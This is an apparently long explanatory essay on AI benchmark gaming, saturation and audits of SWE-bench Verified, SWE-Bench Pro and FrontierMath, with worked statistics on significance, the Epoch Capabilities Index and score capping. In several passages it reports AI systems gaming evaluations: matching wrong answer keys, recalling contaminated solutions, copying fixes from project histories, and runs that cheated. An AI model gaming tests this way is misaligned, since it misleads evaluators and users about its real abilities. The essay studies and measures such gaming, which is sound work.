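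ARC Prize uses the Standard result to compare models, and it excludes systems specially prepared for its games. A programmer who has studied the games can write useful strategies into a harness, and the score would then partly measure the programmer's understanding.

There is also a good case for allowing other harnesses, because customers get the software along with the model. A standard harness may favor models trained with similar tools. Banning other harnesses could also discourage developers from working on useful software around the model.

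An evaluator can check whether the preparation helps beyond the benchmark by freezing the harness and running it on new kinds of tasks that its makers have not seen. If the advantage remains, it belongs to the system; otherwise, the harness was fitted to the benchmark. Publishing the standard and special results side by side, as ARC Prize did for Astra, serves readers interested in either result.

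### How common is gaming?

Branford and Kraft (2026) treat the Llama 4 case in *The Benchmark Trap* as a warning that powerful companies use benchmarks for their own ends, but they concede that widespread deliberate misconduct is hard, if not impossible, to prove. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of such misconduct across many scores and found no clear evidence.

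Their method places models and benchmarks on one scale. It predicts the score of model m on benchmark b as

score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b determines how steeply scores rise with capability. Here σ is a sigmoid that runs from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The team fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

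To test for gaming, they compared nine "optimized-for" benchmarks, on which at least one of eight leading developers had publicly reported a result, with ten others. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later so that the two groups would be similarly difficult. If developers tune models for the benchmarks they publicise, or report results on them selectively, the models should look more capable on the first group.

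The models did look slightly more capable, by an average of 0.12 units. The leading models improve by about 0.55 units a year, so that is two to three months of progress. Ho and colleagues divided the benchmarks at random many times to see how large a gap chance would produce. The p-value averaged 0.22 and ranged from 0.1 to 0.37 depending on which benchmark they used to fix the scale, so the difference is not statistically significant.

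The result is evidence against a large advantage on the publicised benchmarks, but the test could have missed several kinds of gaming:

- With only 19 benchmarks, a moderate effect is hard to distinguish from chance, and the estimate does point towards gaming.
- The labels are rough. A developer may tune for a benchmark without publishing its result, or publish a result without having tuned for it. Both errors make the two groups more alike.
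- The test averages over models. If one model in ten had gained 0.6 units by gaming, the average would rise by only 0.06.
- The team had left out systems that developers had heavily optimised for a single benchmark, such as special agent software for SWE-bench Verified. This made the capability estimates more representative, but it also removed some of the likeliest cases.
- The data doesn't include Arena, so the test has no bearing on the private variants or the experimental Maverick.

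The formula has another blind spot. Suppose that every model gains the same amount g on a benchmark through gaming. Its capability there appears to be C_m + g, but

C_m + g − D_b = C_m − (D_b − g).

The fit can therefore treat the benchmark as easier by g and leave its estimates of the models' capabilities unchanged, so this comparison would largely miss gaming that all developers practise equally. Detecting such gaming requires an outside measure, such as fresh tasks of known difficulty.

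Google DeepMind, one of the eight developers, paid for the study. Two of the five researchers work there, and the other three are at Epoch AI. The team published its code, so others can repeat the test with different labels.

### Evaluation as a game

A developer can also specialise in the kinds of tasks that a benchmark contains without seeing any of its questions. *Strategic Evaluation*, a 2026 conference paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues, models this as a game. The evaluator announces how it will choose tasks and compute the score, the developer chooses a model to maximise that score, and the evaluator then runs the test. The evaluator wants good performance on every task that matters to society, but knows only some of those tasks.

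If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that no such benchmark that leaves out relevant tasks can guarantee the best outcome for society. They propose instead to keep the set secret and draw one task from it at random.

Keeping the set of tests secret can encourage developers to work on skills that the benchmark doesn't measure. Suppose the evaluator has tests in English and French, and the developer knows that many users write in Swahili. The developer could ignore Swahili if the set were published, but if it is secret, the developer may suspect a Swahili test and train for one, even though the evaluator never thought of it.

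This works only if the developer's guesses are good. Society's loss is at most

4 × B × TV,

where B is the largest possible difference between two models on a task, and TV is the distance between the developer's beliefs about the test and what matters to society. TV runs from 0, when they match, to 1, when they have nothing in common. The loss can never exceed B, so the guarantee is empty once TV passes 0.25.

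A score based on one task is also very noisy. Drawing k tasks divides the variance by about k, but it reveals more about the secret set each time. In the paper's model of repeated testing, the limit on the loss after m revealed tasks is

4 × B × m / (m + F),

where F is the number of tasks in the world. If there are 1,000 kinds of tasks and the evaluator reveals 20 a month, the limit is 0.08B after one month and 0.77B after a year. After 17 months it exceeds B and guarantees nothing. This is a worst case and not a forecast, but it supports the advice of Truong and colleagues to keep adding newly discovered kinds of tasks. Fresh questions of the old kinds would not be enough, because the developer has learned what kinds to expect. The Ladder doesn't address this problem either, as it protects a fixed dataset.

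The evidence consists of proofs and a partly simulated experiment with questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, so it doesn't show how real companies would respond. Best-of-N selection also inflates scores more when the random test is small. If scores vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points, the best of ten tries gains 4.6 points on a 100-task test, which has a standard error of 3, and 15 points on a nine-task test, which has a standard error of 10. An evaluator who uses small secret tests therefore needs a strict limit on attempts.

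### What a published score must disclose

1. The exact version of the model, and whether it is the one that customers can use. Arena requires developers to confirm this in writing when it lists a model before its public release.
2. The number of variants, runs and settings that the developer tried, including any it withdrew, with all their scores if possible. Even the number alone lets readers estimate how much of the result could be luck.
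3. Whether the score includes the data that the developer used to choose the model. If it does, readers should treat it as provisional.
4. The harness, prompt, tools, reasoning setting, number of attempts and budget. A result under special conditions should appear next to one under the benchmark's standard conditions.
5. The number of tasks or votes, the standard error, and any tasks that the evaluator left out.
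6. The share of runs that cheated, and how the evaluator counted them.
7. The version of the scoring rule. Arena keeps a public log of such changes. In October 2026, it replaced the simple rules that detected an agent's failed commands with an AI judge, changed the formula and renamed the measure, so readers know not to compare old and new values.
8. Who paid for the benchmark and who had access to its tasks. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems by Epoch AI, and then used it to advertise its o3 model. Branford and Kraft report that the two organisations had agreed to keep their partnership secret until o3's release, and that OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. This doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise, but people who read the announcement had no way to take the risk into account.

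## Recognising a saturated score and repairing or retiring it

A benchmark is saturated when the leading systems all score close to the maximum. Full disclosure then doesn't help much, because the score no longer separates those systems, and many of the points they still miss may be for faulty items that a system can't get right without gaming the benchmark.

### Is a one-point lead real?

A score of p on n items has a standard error of about √(p(1 − p) / n). On 500 items, that is 0.97 points for a system scoring 95% and 0.88 points for one scoring 96%. If the two systems answered separate samples of 500 items, the standard error of the difference is √(0.97² + 0.88²) = 1.3 points, so a one-point lead could easily be due to chance. The lead would have to be about 2.6 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. A one-point lead would need about 3,300 items per system to reach that level.

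This calculation treats the items as independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) shows that the standard error can be more than three times as large when the calculation accounts for groups of related questions. SWE-bench Verified draws its 500 tasks from only 12 software projects, so the simple formula probably understates its standard error too.

Two systems usually answer the same items, which makes the comparison more precise. For each item, let d be 1 if only B gets it right, −1 if only A does, and 0 if they both succeed or both fail. The standard error of B's lead is then the standard deviation of d divided by √n, a formula that *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) recommends over the unpaired one. With 500 items:

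| Scores of A and B | Only A right | Only B right | Standard error, separate samples | Standard error, same items | Exact p-value, same items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 96% | 10 | 15 | 1.3 points | 1.0 points | 0.42 |
| 95% and 96% | 0 | 5 | 1.3 points | 0.4 points | 0.06 |
| 95% and 97% | 2 | 12 | 1.2 points | 0.7 points | 0.01 |

The p-value is the chance of a split at least this uneven if the two systems were equally likely to win each disagreement. The two-point lead in the last row would be inconclusive if the systems had been tested on separate samples, but it is fairly convincing when both answer the same items. The one-point lead remains doubtful even if B answers correctly every item that A does, plus five more.

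*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends paired comparison, and accepts the normal approximation for tests with more than about 100 questions. Near the maximum score that threshold is too low, because the comparison depends only on the questions where the two models' results differ, and there are few of them. In the second row, the normal approximation gives a p-value of 0.02 instead of 0.06.

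### Saturated or only stuck

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated if its top systems are statistically alike and also near the highest score that seems attainable. If they are alike but still far below that level, the benchmark has stagnated, and a new kind of system may separate them again. To measure how alike they are, Akhtar and colleagues compare the best score with the fifth best:

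R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, index = exp(−R²).

The index is close to 1 when the gap between the top and fifth scores is small relative to its standard error. The index calculates that error as if the benchmark had only √n items, so that huge benchmarks don't get a low index just because of their size. For a benchmark with 500 items, a top score of 96% and a fifth score of 93%, the error is 6.8 points and the index is 0.82, which is classed as high saturation. Using all 500 items would give an error of 1.4 points and an index of 0.01, which is classed as low.

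By one saturation index, 29 of 60 text benchmarks were saturated. Changing how the formula counts items barely affects the order of the benchmarks, but it often changes their labels. Only 18% kept the same label, out of five, when the formula used the full number of items. The index also doesn't account for how high the scores are, so a benchmark on which five systems tied at 30% would get an index of 1.

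Older benchmarks were more often saturated, and expert-curated benchmarks lasted longer. Private test data made little difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had it, which is too few to tell whether it helps.

### Why the last points are cheap to game

If 15 of a benchmark's 500 answer keys (3%) are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly scores 97%. A system that scores 99% must have matched at least ten of the wrong keys. Solving the questions doesn't lead to those answers, so contamination is a likely explanation.

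A 99% score could have other explanations. Some of the 15 items counted as errors may be ambiguous, with a key that gives one of two defensible answers. If all of them are, a perfect, honest system would match the key on about half of them and average 98.5% overall, so 99% would be unremarkable. The 3% error rate may also be an estimate from a sample. If an auditor finds 3 errors in 100 items, the true rate is probably between 0.6% and 8.5%. The system may also have learned the same misconception that misled the person who wrote the key.

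Wrong answer keys can also put a worse system ahead of a better one. A system that solves 475 of the 485 sound items and has memorised the wrong keys for the other 15 scores 98%, while a system that answers all 500 correctly scores 97%.

At 95%, an honest developer can gain at most ten more sound items, probably the hardest ones. Memorising the other 15 takes no more effort than memorising easy items, and five memorised answers raise the score by a full point. They would rarely change the order of systems whose scores are spread between 40% and 70%.

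### The audits of 2026

Three large audits have since shown that answer keys and tests can be much worse than in this example.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 software tasks and keeping 500. By early 2026 the best score was rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the slow progress was due to the models or the tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked the problems they reported.

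The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of the flawed tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for extra features, and the remaining seven had other faults.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3, a strong model, had trouble with, and overly strict tests cause such trouble. The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, well above the earlier estimate of 5% to 10% in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. The selection also made the audit unlikely to find overly lenient tests, since o3 would usually have passed them.

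If no honest system could pass the 82 tasks, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. In April, a co-creator of SWE-bench called the benchmark saturated at 93.9% in the Hacker News discussion *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. A system with that score fails only about 30 tasks, so it must pass at least 51 of the 82.

Some of those passes may be fair, since OpenAI describes the flawed tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, and a good guess at a function's name can be enough to pass. But OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, the model mentioned a parameter from a later release of the software. The tests required that parameter, but the task description left it out. The ten points above 83.6% are therefore weak evidence of programming skill.

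OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automatic filter that flagged 286 of the tasks for closer review. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while engineers, five to a task, judged 249 of them broken (34.1%). OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two, but the true share could be higher because neither group reviewed the other 445 tasks.

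Lenient tests, which let incomplete work pass, were the main fault in 4.1% of tasks according to this audit's agent-assisted review and 9.4% according to its engineers. Excluding those tasks, 23% to 25% of the benchmark consists of tasks that a correct solution may fail, which would put the highest honest score at roughly 75% to 77%. The best reported score was already above that. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* mentions an independent audit of the full set with a similar result, finding 15% to 24% of the cases unsolvable. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

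On 11 May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says that the 12 June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, so 147 of the original 350 (42%) had errors, including 19 of the 50 in Tier 4, the hardest tier.

The correction raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch AI's announcements. The old version had therefore marked some right answers wrong, so its scores understated what the systems could do, but they were a reasonable guide to which system was better.

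### Correcting the items

Correcting the benchmark is the obvious remedy, but it takes a lot of work. OpenAI's two audits needed at least 828 and 1,430 reviews by engineers. Removing items also makes the score less precise. Tier 4 of FrontierMath now has 43 problems, two of them public, so each of the 41 private problems is worth 2.4 percentage points.

An audit helps other people only if they know which items are faulty. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, objects that OpenAI published its findings on both software benchmarks without labelling the individual tasks. He wants every leaderboard to report what its reviewers removed, what unstated requirements the tests contain, and a second score on any cleaner subset.

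A second score that excludes the flawed tasks could reverse a ranking. Suppose system X passes 400 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, including 30 of the 82 flawed ones, and system Y passes 390, including five flawed ones. X leads by 80% to 78% on all 500 tasks, but Y leads by 92% to 89% on the other 418.

The choice of items to audit can also bias the result. If a developer examines only the items that its own model fails, the corrections will mostly help that model. A fairer audit covers the items that any of several leading systems fail, plus a random sample of the items they all pass.

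Scores from before and after a benchmark is corrected are not comparable. The designer can regrade stored answers if only the answer key has changed, but older systems have to answer a question again if its wording has changed. Epoch AI has published scores on the corrected FrontierMath for some earlier models, so those models can be compared with newer ones.

### Adding harder items

A question separates two systems best when its difficulty is close to their ability. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) build an economic model on this idea and conclude that replacement questions become ever more expensive, because only a few experts can write ones hard enough for the best systems. The steep rise in cost is an assumption of the model, and their labour data comes from micro1, a company whose platform supplies such experts. Still, it is plausible that problems that take a professional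 mathematician days to solve are also slow to write.

A benchmark of 1,000 equally difficult questions can detect small differences between systems near that level, but it saturates soon after they pass it. Spreading the questions over a wide range of difficulty makes the benchmark last longer, but fewer questions are useful for any one comparison, so the results are noisier.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* introduces a set of 68 open mathematical problems that needs no answer key, because a system must submit its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check the proof. However, someone has to translate each problem into Lean, and a faulty translation could turn a hard problem into an easy one. Fifty translations came from an existing Google project, and AI wrote the other 18, which Epoch AI says may contain errors.

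If the designer adds harder items and averages them with the old ones, new scores can't be compared with earlier ones. A system that solves 475 of 500 old items and 20 of 100 new ones drops from 95% to 82.5%, even though the system hasn't changed. Reporting a separate score for each set avoids this. The designer should also run several older systems on the new set, because the two scales can be linked only through systems scored on both.

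### Reporting the error rate or log-odds

The error rate makes progress near the maximum easier to see, since going from 98% to 99% halves the errors. Log-odds have a similar effect. They are 0 at 50%, 2.94 at 95%, 3.18 at 96% and 4.60 at 99%.

Neither adds any information. The difference between 95% and 96% on 500 items is 0.23 in log-odds, with a standard error of 0.31 if the two scores come from separate samples. The lead is about three-quarters of a standard error, the same as in percentage points.

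Errors in the answer key distort both measures. If 15 of the 500 answers in the key are wrong and neither system matches any of them, the systems scoring 95% and 96% have 25 and 20 recorded errors but only 10 and 5 real ones. The better system makes half as many real errors, but its recorded error rate is only a fifth lower.

The time series can continue because anyone can convert old scores with the same formula, except for a perfect score, whose log-odds are infinite.

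### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for educational tests, estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. Examiners can then compare students who took different exams. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does the same for AI models, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. It uses the formula with which Ho and colleagues looked for signs of gaming:

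expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

As before, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. For a model with a capability of 150, α(C − D) is 0.21 × (150 − 145.4) = 0.97 on ARC-AGI, so its expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.97)) = 72%. On WeirdML it is 59%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML, so WeirdML should take longer to saturate.

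Turning the formula round gives the capability that a score implies, C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α. For ARC-AGI:

| Score | Implied ECI | Effect of one more point |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 145.4 | +0.2 |
| 72% | 149.9 | +0.2 |
| 95% | 159.4 | +1.1 |
| 98% | 163.9 | +3.3 |

A one-point gain at 98% moves the estimate about 14 times as much as a one-point gain at 72%, whether it comes from skill, a memorised answer or an error in the answer key. A ceiling below 100% also shifts the estimate. If 3% of the answers in the key were wrong, the attainable maximum would be 97%. A score of 95% would then be 97.9% of that maximum, and the implied ECI would be 163.8 instead of 159.4. An error of 4.4 points is serious because, according to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index was launched.

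The index limits this problem by combining many benchmarks and by assuming that scores near the ends of the scale are less noisy but also less sensitive. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. It still can't show which of two closely scored models is better. Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend* puts GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7 (range 159.0 to 164.9) and Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 (range 159.3 to 165.8).

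*A benchmark is a sensor*, a forum post, uses a simplified version of the model to show how uncertainty grows as scores near the maximum. A score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4 implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while 95% implies 176 ± 4. The post assumes constant noise but notes that real scores vary less near the ends. If the noise shrinks as Epoch AI assumes, the range at 95% would be about ± 1.7, still more than twice as wide as at 50%.

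The index is the most useful of these remedies for comparing models over time. It remains usable after a single benchmark saturates, and old benchmarks that no longer separate the leading models still help to place earlier ones. But refitting the index can change the values of models whose own results haven't changed, so a comparison should take all its values from the same version. A new, very hard benchmark also adds little at first. Ho and colleagues expect its estimated difficulty to be too high while nearly all systems score close to zero on it.

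Combining benchmarks doesn't remove gaming. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can inflate their models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by tuning them for particular benchmarks, and it sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. A single number also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* tries using four separate abilities instead of one.

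### Did skill or gaming produce the high scores?

Saturation is good news if the items are sound and the systems solve them honestly, because the benchmark has then served its purpose. Items with known wrong keys help show whether this has happened. Suppose systems A and B both score 97% on the 500-item benchmark with 15 wrong keys. A matches none of the wrong keys, so it has solved all 485 sound items, while B matches 12 and has solved only 473 sound items. An auditor who finds wrong keys should therefore remove those items from the score but record which systems match the wrong keys.

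| Check | If the capability is there | If gaming raised the score |
|---|---|---|
| Items with wrong keys or hidden requirements | The system fails most of them | It passes many of them |
| Correcting wrong keys | The score rises | The score rises little or falls |
| Fresh items of equal difficulty | The score holds | The score drops |
| Asking for an item by its number alone | The system can't supply it | It recites the text or the solution |
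| Other tests of the same skill | Results are about as good | Results are clearly worse |

The rise in FrontierMath scores after the correction points to capability under the second check. GPT-5.2's passes on almost impossible tasks point to contamination under the first, even if nobody intended it. None of the signs is conclusive on its own. OpenAI found that Gemini 3 Flash could give details of one SWE-bench task and its solution from the task's number, but a model that has seen a solution might also have been able to solve the task without it. Worse results on other tests can come from specialisation.

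Experts can also inspect work that passed. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed patches for its tasks and would have rejected many that the grader had accepted. The rejections show that a score near 100% would not mean that the systems have mastered the job. They don't prove gaming, since a patch can pass the tests without exploiting them and still fall short of what a maintainer wants.

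### When to retire a benchmark

A designer can compare the leader's score with the ceiling, the highest score a system can legitimately reach, and check whether the remaining gap is larger than the smallest difference the benchmark can detect. With 500 items, a ceiling of 97% and a leader at 95%, only 2 points remain, while the smallest gap that can be reliably detected using separate samples is about 2.6 points. Paired comparison may keep the benchmark useful a little longer, but it is time to stop using it to rank the leaders. If faulty items are lowering the ceiling, the designer should repair them first, since this may reveal a difference between systems that looked equal.

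A benchmark that is retired for some systems can still be used for others. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-bench Verified* analyses the results of 134 systems on all 500 tasks and lists the benchmark as not saturated, probably because many of those systems are far from the top. The data can also help repair the benchmark. The lab estimates a difficulty for each task and an ability for each system, and a task that strong systems fail but weak ones pass is worth checking.

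A saturated benchmark is also still useful for detecting regressions. If an update lowers a model's score from 95% to 90% on 500 sound items, the drop is about three standard errors even without pairing the results by item, and the developer should find out what caused it.

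## Measuring what a robust score costs in predictive validity

Capping results, rewriting faulty items and correcting for length all change what a score can predict. A designer who adds one of these protections should check whether the score still predicts the outcome its users care about, and whether it predicts that outcome better than the unprotected score once developers start optimising for the benchmark.

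### A validation procedure

1. Choose an outside criterion for the score to predict.
2. Compute a raw and a robust version of the score from the same runs.
3. Compare how well each version predicts the criterion for systems that the designer did not use when choosing the scoring rule.
4. Check whether either version adds anything to a general capability index.
5. Repeat the comparison once developers know the metric and have had time to optimise for it.

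*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* gives the example of someone who picks a model to fill in tax forms because of its reasoning score. That person needs evidence that the score correlates strongly with skill at filling in the forms. The best criterion is usually a measure of the work itself, such as the share of completed forms that an accountant finds correct.

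A second benchmark is an easier criterion to use, but two benchmarks can agree even when they don't measure the same capability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks rank 53 models. Benchmarks of different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed as closely as benchmarks of the same capability. In some cases, sharing a score format affected agreement more than sharing a subject. A multiple-choice criterion may therefore make a multiple-choice benchmark look more valid than it is.

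The designer should choose the cap or other rule before looking at the criterion, because if twenty caps are tried, the one that predicts best may do so by luck. Testing the rule on new systems also guards against this, but a minor update of an old model isn't new enough. Models from one family share much of their training, so it is safer to hold out whole families.

#### A test on commonsense benchmarks

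Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, carried out the first four steps for tests of common sense. They ran 23 models from six families on four popular multiple-choice benchmarks and a repaired version of each. Two of the repairs filtered out problematic questions, and the other two reworded the questions. They also ran the models on eight other tasks, such as working out what a character wrongly believes, to serve as criteria.

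The repaired benchmarks mostly ranked the models as the originals did, and they were no better at predicting performance on the eight tasks. The clearest difference was between WinoGrande, a test of ambiguous pronouns, and its reworded version, WinoWhat. WinoGrande scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with scores on the false-belief task, compared with 0.35 for WinoWhat, because rewording had changed what the benchmark measured.

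These results are a limited guide to real use. The criteria are themselves short tests of 31 to about 200 items each, and Gevers and Daelemans scored them by the same method as the benchmarks. The models were open and had at most 72 billion parameters. Still, the study shows why a designer can't assume that a cleaner benchmark predicts better.

#### What the score adds to a general index

A strong model tends to do well on everything, so almost any benchmark correlates with almost any criterion. The partial correlation removes the part that a general index G already explains:

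partial correlation = (r_SC − r_SG × r_CG) / √((1 − r_SG²)(1 − r_CG²)).

Here r_SC is the correlation between the score and the criterion, r_SG is the correlation between the score and the index, and r_CG is the correlation between the criterion and the index. If r_SC = 0.70, r_SG = 0.85 and r_CG = 0.75, the partial correlation is 0.0625 / 0.348 = 0.18. The score therefore explains only about 3% of the variation in the criterion that the index leaves unexplained, despite its correlation of 0.70 with the criterion.

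When Gevers and Daelemans controlled for model size, family and three benchmarks unrelated to common sense, none of the partial correlations remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. This is weak evidence against the benchmarks because the study included so few models. They also trained a statistical model on five model families and used it to predict results for the sixth. For the false-belief task, adding the commonsense scores raised R², the share of variation explained, from −0.28 to 0.48. A negative R² means the prediction was worse than guessing the average. For sarcasm, R² stayed negative whatever they added.

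*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) shows that a general index can be a strong baseline. It covers 96 model configurations scored on twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps. The average of the other eleven benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in a held-out economic benchmark. Replacing that average with three separate factors raised the figure to 81%, but the average predicted better when the prediction method was based on decision trees.

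The criterion in this study was another benchmark, so the 77% doesn't show how well any score predicts performance on actual economic work. Zhu also found that release date alone explained about half the variation in the main factor. A designer should compare systems released at about the same time, or include release date in the regression. Otherwise a score can look valid just because it and the criterion both improve from year to year.

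#### Repeating the test once the score is a target

A fall in the correlation after publication need not mean gaming. Suppose a score originally correlates at 0.70 with the criterion, and the next generation of systems is only half as spread out in its scores. With the same linear relationship and the same error, the correlation falls to

0.70 × 0.5 / √(1 − 0.49 + 0.49 × 0.25) = 0.44.

The designer should therefore compare the raw and robust versions on the same systems at both dates. If the raw version has lost much more of its correlation than the robust one, a general narrowing of the field is unlikely to explain the loss.

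A contest organiser could run a cleaner test by telling a random half of the teams that the capped score decides the prizes and the other half that the raw score does. The organiser would then measure every team on a hidden criterion. Comparing the two halves would separate the effect of the incentive from other changes over time.

### What to expect from a normally distributed score

The author calculated the figures in this part rather than taking them from a study. The figures show how large a loss in predictive validity to expect under simple assumptions.

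Let T be a system's true capability, measured in standard deviations from the average, and let it follow a normal distribution. Suppose the score measures T exactly and the criterion is C = bT + e, where the error e has nothing to do with T. For any version Y of the score that depends only on T,

corr(Y, C) = corr(Y, T) × corr(T, C).

The factor corr(Y, T) is therefore the share of the correlation that survives.

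For a pass/fail outcome split at the median, Y is 1 if T is above 0 and 0 otherwise. The covariance of Y and T is the height of the normal curve at its centre, 1/√(2π) = 0.399. Half of the systems pass, so Y has a standard deviation of 0.5. The surviving share is 0.399 / 0.5 = 0.80.

*A cap one standard deviation above the mean.* Y is the smaller of T and 1. The height of the normal curve at 1 is φ(1) = 0.242, and the share of systems below 1 is Φ(1) = 0.841. Integration gives

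mean of Y = −φ(1) + 1 − Φ(1) = −0.083

mean of Y² = 1 − φ(1) = 0.758

variance of Y = 0.758 − 0.083² = 0.751

covariance of Y and T = Φ(1) = 0.841.

The share of predictive validity that survives the cap is 0.841 / √0.751 = 0.97. The cap gives the top 16% of systems the same score but preserves all differences among the other 84%.

Now suppose exploits raise a random 5% of results by 10 standard deviations. The uncapped score's variance becomes 1 + 10² × 0.05 × 0.95 = 5.75, but its covariance with true capability T is still 1, so their correlation falls to 1 / √5.75 = 0.42.

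With the cap, practically all the inflated results land exactly on 1:

covariance = 0.95 × 0.841 = 0.799

mean = 0.95 × (−0.083) + 0.05 = −0.029

mean of squares = 0.95 × 0.758 + 0.05 = 0.770

correlation = 0.799 / √(0.770 − 0.029²) = 0.91.

The same method gives the other rows of this table:

| Scoring rule | No inflation | 5% of results inflated |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Cap 2 standard deviations above the mean | 1.00 | 0.88 |
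| Cap 1 standard deviation above the mean | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Pass/fail at the median | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Pass/fail 1 standard deviation above the mean | 0.66 | 0.57 |

If the true capability correlates at 0.70 with the criterion, capping at one standard deviation lowers the score's correlation from 0.70 to 0.68 before anyone games it. After gaming, the capped score correlates at 0.64 and the uncapped score at 0.29.

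With inflation this large, the cap improves predictive validity overall if exploits affect more than about one result in 1,600. It helps much less when the inflation is modest. If the same 5% of results rise by only 2 standard deviations, the correlation with true capability is about 0.92 with or without the cap.

These results also depend on the assumptions. If the criterion stops improving one standard deviation above the mean, capping the score loses no correlation, and the uncapped score keeps only 97% of it. If weaker systems are more likely to use exploits, both versions do worse than the table indicates.

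#### Averaging over many tasks

The losses in the table apply when each system has only one result. Most benchmarks average many tasks, which makes pass/fail scoring much less costly. Suppose a system's result on each task is T plus independent noise with the same variance as T, and the pass mark is the median. Over n tasks, the correlations with T are

average raw result: 1 / √(1 + 1/n)

share of tasks passed: 0.282 / √(1/12 + 1/(6n)).

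The 0.282 is the covariance between T and a system's chance of passing. That chance is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across systems, which gives the 1/12. Random variation in whether each attempt passes adds the 1/(6n).

| Tasks | Average raw result | Share of tasks passed | Correlation kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 80% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 94% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 97% |

A better system passes more tasks, so the pass rate reflects how good a system is, even though no single pass does. This works only if some systems pass tasks that others fail.

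#### How many systems the comparison needs

A small loss in predictive validity is hard to detect. The gap between correlations of 0.70 and 0.68 has a standard error of about 0.04 with 23 systems, the number in the commonsense study, by the usual large-sample formula for two correlations that share a variable. A designer would need roughly 600 systems to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, and roughly 100 to have the same chance of detecting the larger loss from pass/fail scoring of a single result, from 0.70 to 0.56.

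Few benchmarks have results from that many independent systems, so a typical comparison can reveal a large loss of predictive validity but can't show that a cap causes none. The damage from gaming would be easier to detect because the gap between 0.64 and 0.29 is much wider.

No study appears to have measured how well a capped AI score predicts an outside outcome both before and after the score became a target. AlpacaEval comes closest. After systems had begun to exploit its judge, a correction for length made its rankings agree better with human rankings. But the correction adjusts for one feature rather than capping the score, and the comparison comes from a single point in time.

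### Do margins carry useful information?

There is better evidence on what a score loses when nobody games it. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) studied how developers can choose training text before an expensive training run. They trained 1,050 models in 14 sizes on 25 collections of text, then tested whether the small models' results show which collections produce the best models at the largest size, a billion parameters.

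The measure of success is *decision accuracy*, the share of pairs of collections for which the small models correctly predict the winner. Guessing would give 50%. With ordinary accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks as the score, models with 150 million parameters predicted the winner for about 80% of pairs.

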